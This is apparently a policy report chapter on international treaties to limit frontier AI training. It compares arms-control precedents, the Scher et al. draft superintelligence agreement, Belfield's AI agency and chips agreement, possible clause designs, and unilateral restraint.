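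A verified limit requires states to agree on a number and on the right of foreigners to check compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects precedents from arms control. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the exits of designated factories in each other's countries for 13 years. They could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, but they could not enter the factories, so each side got evidence about missiles while revealing little else.

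Verified limits fail when states cheat in places that nobody monitors. Factory inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance. The unverified ban on biological weapons failed more badly. Verification also takes a lot of equipment. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals to track nuclear material.

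A small club of countries needs broad agreement among its members but not with anyone else. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through a committee, CoCom, which restricted sales of nuclear materials, weapons and goods such as semiconductors to communist countries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that advanced AI chips suit this approach even better than nuclear technology. For many steps in making these chips, there are only one to three companies that do the work, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under similar controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

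A club may exclude the states whose restraint matters most. Exclusion also gives those states a reason to make the restricted goods themselves, and once they do, the club has no leverage over them.

A framework convention begins with principles and a commitment to keep meeting, and members add duties later. At first, they need to agree only that there may be a problem worth studying. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but not to reduce any chemical. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required them to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases, and in 1990 they agreed to phase those gases out. Members also let a large majority tighten existing controls for everyone, so one reluctant government could not block a change. But a framework may not lead to strong enough duties. Governments signed the climate convention in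 1992, and global emissions are still rising.

### Depth against membership

A treaty that requires more of its members will usually have fewer of them. Suppose that, of ten states, the first would accept a cut of at most 1 unit in some dangerous activity, the second at most 2, and so on up to 10. A treaty requires the same cut from every member, and states outside it cut nothing.

| Cut required | Members | Total cut | Smallest cut by any of the ten states |
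|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

For greenhouse gases, where the total matters, a treaty with six members that requires 5 units does three times as much good as one that includes everybody. But if a single reckless AI project could endanger the world, the last column matters more, and only the shallowest treaty achieves anything. States can deepen that treaty by making membership worth more. If members receive something worth another 3 units to each state, such as access to advanced chips, even the least willing state will accept a cut of 4.

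Shallow treaties can look more successful than they are. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. If no company planned a training run above 10²⁷ operations, every government would comply with a limit of 10²⁸, but the limit would change nothing.

Downs and his colleagues were replying to scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who thought governments mostly break treaties because the rules are unclear or because they lack the means to comply. If that is right, advice and assistance should work better than punishment. Downs and his colleagues answered that punishment seems unnecessary only because most treaties are shallow. The more each side gives up under an agreement, the more it can gain by cheating while the other complies, so deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Each account can be true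 of some treaties. Assistance may help a poor country that fails to report a disease outbreak because it lacks laboratories, but it would not stop a great power from secretly training a forbidden AI system.

The main defence of shallow agreements is that they make deeper ones easier to reach. Members collect data, train inspectors and learn whether their partners keep small promises, which makes larger promises less risky. Belfield points out, for example, that the IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency was founded. The IAEA now has 178 members and carries out intrusive inspections.

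Ozone and nuclear safeguards are favorable examples for the view that shallow agreements deepen over time. Companies found substitutes for the ozone-destroying gases, which made deeper cuts cheaper, and both superpowers wanted inspectors to watch other countries' reactors. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in the 1980s to exchange information voluntarily, but they still have no inspections. The American and Soviet governments relied on satellites to verify their 1972 missile limits and did not accept inspectors at missile factories until 1987. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy on secrecy, so trust from the earlier treaties is at most part of the explanation. A shallow agreement seems to deepen when members come to see further restraint as easier or more necessary. Information from the agreement can help change their minds, but meetings are not enough to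 do so.

Governments can also start with a deep agreement among a few states and admit others later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that this can produce deeper cooperation than admitting everyone at the start, because the keenest members set the rules before the reluctant ones join. The approach is risky if the latecomers can cause a catastrophe before they join.

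Scher and colleagues describe, without recommending it, a hypothetical path for AI that starts with shallow commitments. The United States and China would begin by declaring that they will not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Next, they would confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems every year and give notice of very large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after those steps. The declarations and disclosures could produce useful information, but neither government would have to give up any capability until it accepted the limits. Agreement on the early steps would therefore be weak evidence that they were ready for the later ones.

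### Two designs for AI

The full agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. Belfield would let development continue under supervision. He compares four institutions: national regulation of the most advanced AI, an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a joint project by the United States and its allies to train the largest models. Belfield designed the agency and the chips agreement to reinforce each other, and the table compares them with the draft agreement.

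| | Draft agreement on superintelligence | AI agency and chips agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Norms it presupposes | Nobody may build superintelligence yet. Foreign inspectors may enter data centres. Governments may restrict research. Force is legitimate as a last resort. | Governments may supervise the largest training runs. Members should meet common safety standards. Exporters may deny chips to states that do not. |
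| What members verify | Where chips are, who makes them and what they compute; training code and data; researchers' activities | Company reports, tests of models, ownership and location of chips, and eventually data centres |
| States outside | No AI chips, then sanctions and, if those fail, sabotage or military strikes | No large supply of advanced chips until they meet the agency's standards |

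The draft agreement sets its limits in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires on-site approval by American and Chinese inspectors for any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the banned level, so a smaller hidden cluster would be of little use on its own.

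Countries that accepted these limits would have to give up training runs of a size that developers have already completed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum. The research ban would be even harder to verify than the training limit, because a few people with ordinary computers might make progress on a new method. The draft relies on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, who would receive protection and, if necessary, asylum.

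The draft's inspection rules are weakest between the parties that distrust each other most. A party can ask to inspect a suspicious site in another country, and inspectors must get access within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus on an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. If the United States or China blocked an inspection under the draft, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services and then decide whether to act alone.

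The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets a party sabotage or bomb AI facilities, whether or not the target state has joined, if there is credible evidence of a prohibited project and other measures have failed or there is no time for them. They justify this as self-defence under the United Nations Charter, although the Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Governments have no shared norm on such attacks, and at the 2026 conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty they could not agree on a text about the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but expect it to develop once leaders understand the danger.

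They also expect some governments to support a halt for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment. Their preamble makes it harder for those governments to join, because every party must express alarm at the prospect that superintelligence would kill everyone. Drafters who wanted an incompletely theorised agreement would leave out that statement and keep the limits.

Belfield's proposal requires much less agreement. It starts from national rules that apply extra scrutiny to training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the maximum in the draft agreement. By his figure, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The draft agreement would have banned that training run because it used 20 times the maximum, but it would have been too small for extra scrutiny under the rules Belfield starts from.

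His agency would begin by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. It could later monitor chips remotely, for example by sending coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, without revealing what it was computing. A similar method could locate chips, because signals take slightly longer to return from more distant chips. The agency would inspect data centres last, and might check only a random selection of chips to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring.

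Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that states do not agree about the danger of AI the way they agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957, and that software is harder to control than uranium. Belfield answers that tests of AI models will provide evidence about the danger, and that training the largest models requires huge, visible data centres. He concedes that faster algorithms, or ways to spread training across many sites, would weaken his case.

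A more serious difficulty is that China would probably not join. Belfield expects the agency's members to be American allies, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He notes that his plan would at least give China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which the export controls of the time did not. But that offer becomes less attractive as China's own chips improve. The agency could set good standards among allies, but it would leave out one of the two states whose restraint matters most. His paper's table of contents lists agreements with adversaries as the last phase of the joint allied project.

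### One limit under three amounts of agreement

Suppose the United States and China consider banning training runs above 10²⁶ operations. With wide overlap, both believe that larger systems could escape human control, that the limit should bind them equally, and that inspections are legitimate. With narrow overlap, they accept the limit for different reasons, and each thinks the other's inspectors are probably spies. With shrinking overlap, they start with wide overlap, but one government is losing its belief in the danger. The clauses in the table are this report's own suggestions.

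| Clause | Wide overlap | Narrow overlap | Shrinking overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | A stated purpose and a number that experts can change | An exact count of operations, with rules for adding runs together | An exact count, with future reductions already scheduled |
| Inspection | Declarations, remote monitoring and spot checks | A fixed number of visits that the host cannot veto | Monitoring that continues even if the limit ends |
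| Response to breaches | A joint finding, then graded penalties | A right to suspend the limit in proportion, without a joint finding | Small automatic penalties, to keep one dispute from ending the treaty |
| Withdrawal | A year's notice and removal of large chip clusters | A few months' notice, with inspectors staying until the end | Long notice, and separate exits from the limit and the monitoring |
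| Review | Changes by a technical body, subject to later approval | Changes only by consent of both, and a fixed expiry date | Continues unless both agree to end it |

Stating a treaty's purpose helps close loopholes. A company could split a forbidden training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations into four runs of 0.75 × 10²⁶ and combine the results. Governments that share the aim of preventing dangerous systems can treat this as an obvious breach. If they agree only on the number, they must specify in the text when several runs count as one, whether later modifications of a finished model count, and how to count less precise calculations. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers some of this with a separate, lower limit for modifying existing models and a standard way to count operations. Negotiators who do not share a purpose need more of these rules, and companies will still find loopholes in them.

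Governments that share a belief in the danger have less reason to cheat or to object to inspectors. Governments that agree on less need to inspect each other more but will tolerate less inspection. A fixed number of visits is a compromise, because it limits intrusion while preventing the host from vetoing the visits. The draft agreement allows up to 20 inspections of suspicious sites per country per year, which could suit rivals well if the host had no veto.

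Speed matters as much as access. Under the draft agreement, a party that faces a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The largest models take months to train, so even a week of questions followed by a visit would leave time to stop a training run, as long as nobody could block the process.

When a breach occurs, governments that share many norms and values can let a joint body decide what happened and start with mild penalties. Rivals may never agree that there was a breach, so they could instead give each side the right to respond in proportion. For example, if one side refuses an inspection, the other could carry out one larger training run. This reduces the gain from cheating, but the response is a second dangerous run. Suspending a benefit such as chip sales would be safer where possible.

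A withdrawal clause has to protect the states that stay. The draft agreement requires a year's notice, and a departing state must either move its large chip clusters abroad under council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. Only governments that expected never to leave would accept this. Rivals would probably insist on something closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a state leave with three months' notice. Three months is short if a state can begin a large training run as soon as the notice expires, so the remaining party would need inspectors in place until the last day.

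The review clause matters more for AI than for most weapons because a fixed limit weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations after three years would produce a system that would have taken 27 times as many operations at the start. To keep ability at the original level, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

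If the parties agree on a lot, they could leave changes to the limit to experts. The draft agreement lets the head of its technical body change the limit immediately in an emergency, but the council must approve the change after 30 days. If the parties agree on little, any reduction would need a new negotiation, so the limit would grow weaker until it expired. Parties that expect to agree less over time should schedule the reductions while both still want them. However, the estimate behind the schedule could be wrong, and a schedule that proved too strict would give the doubtful government another reason to leave.

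A treaty that continues by default also helps when support is falling. New START had a fixed end date, and inspection rights ended when it expired. If the United States and Russia had agreed separately on inspections and data exchanges, these might have outlasted the treaty's limits. Governments could still ignore a treaty with no end date if they no longer believed in it, but they would have to break it openly, whereas they can let an expiring treaty lapse by doing nothing.

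Fear of losing a race can reduce what governments will agree to, even if their basic values stay the same. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that American and Chinese talk of an AI race has reduced international coordination to declarations of principle. He disputes the underlying assumption that speed brings a lasting lead, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. If leads are that short, a government gives up less by accepting a limit than it fears. But a government nearly level with its rival may also think one more effort would put it ahead.

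### What a state can do alone

A government can show restraint without waiting for a treaty, but it is difficult to convince a rival of that restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could persuade other governments that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If those governments expected such a threat, they might attack before the United States acquired the AI. This kind of restraint limits how a state uses AI but not whether it builds it, so it could make war less likely without reducing the risk of losing control of the technology.

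One option is for a government to make a public promise that it would suffer for breaking. Such a promise gives little assurance if breaking it would bring a much larger gain. Suppose a government would lose 10 units of value in reputation by breaking its promise, but gain 100 by dominating its rivals. An aggressive government would make the same promise as a peaceful one, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it. By then, other countries might be unable to punish it. American voters might not punish their own government either if the country seemed to benefit.

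Intentions can also change. A rival may trust the current president but not the next, or may expect any president to become more aggressive once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival in this way. They say the mechanisms that might reassure rivals most are speculative, partly because some depend on technology that does not exist. More practical options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI systems behave, and changing the government's internal procedures for using them.

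The United States may not need to reassure a rival completely, because the rival will usually be unsure whether AI can bring dominance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would achieve it if so, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The rival would then put the overall danger at 15 per cent. If it would attack only when the danger was above 10 per cent, the United States would need to lower the 60 per cent figure to 40. If American dominance were certain, the United States would have to lower it to 10, which is much harder.

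Past cases suggest that rivals believe restraint more readily when they can observe it. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere again as long as other states refrained. The Soviet government could detect such tests, and it signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty two months later, although the two sides had been negotiating for years. President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was just as public and went further, but it did not reassure Soviet officials such as Alibek, who had no way to check it.

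A promise to limit AI training would be hard to check from a distance. Scher and colleagues urge governments to avoid building secret data centres and to share the locations of large ones. A state could do both without a treaty. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. But finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. A government that wanted rivals to believe it had stopped training larger models would also have to let outsiders check how it used the chips.
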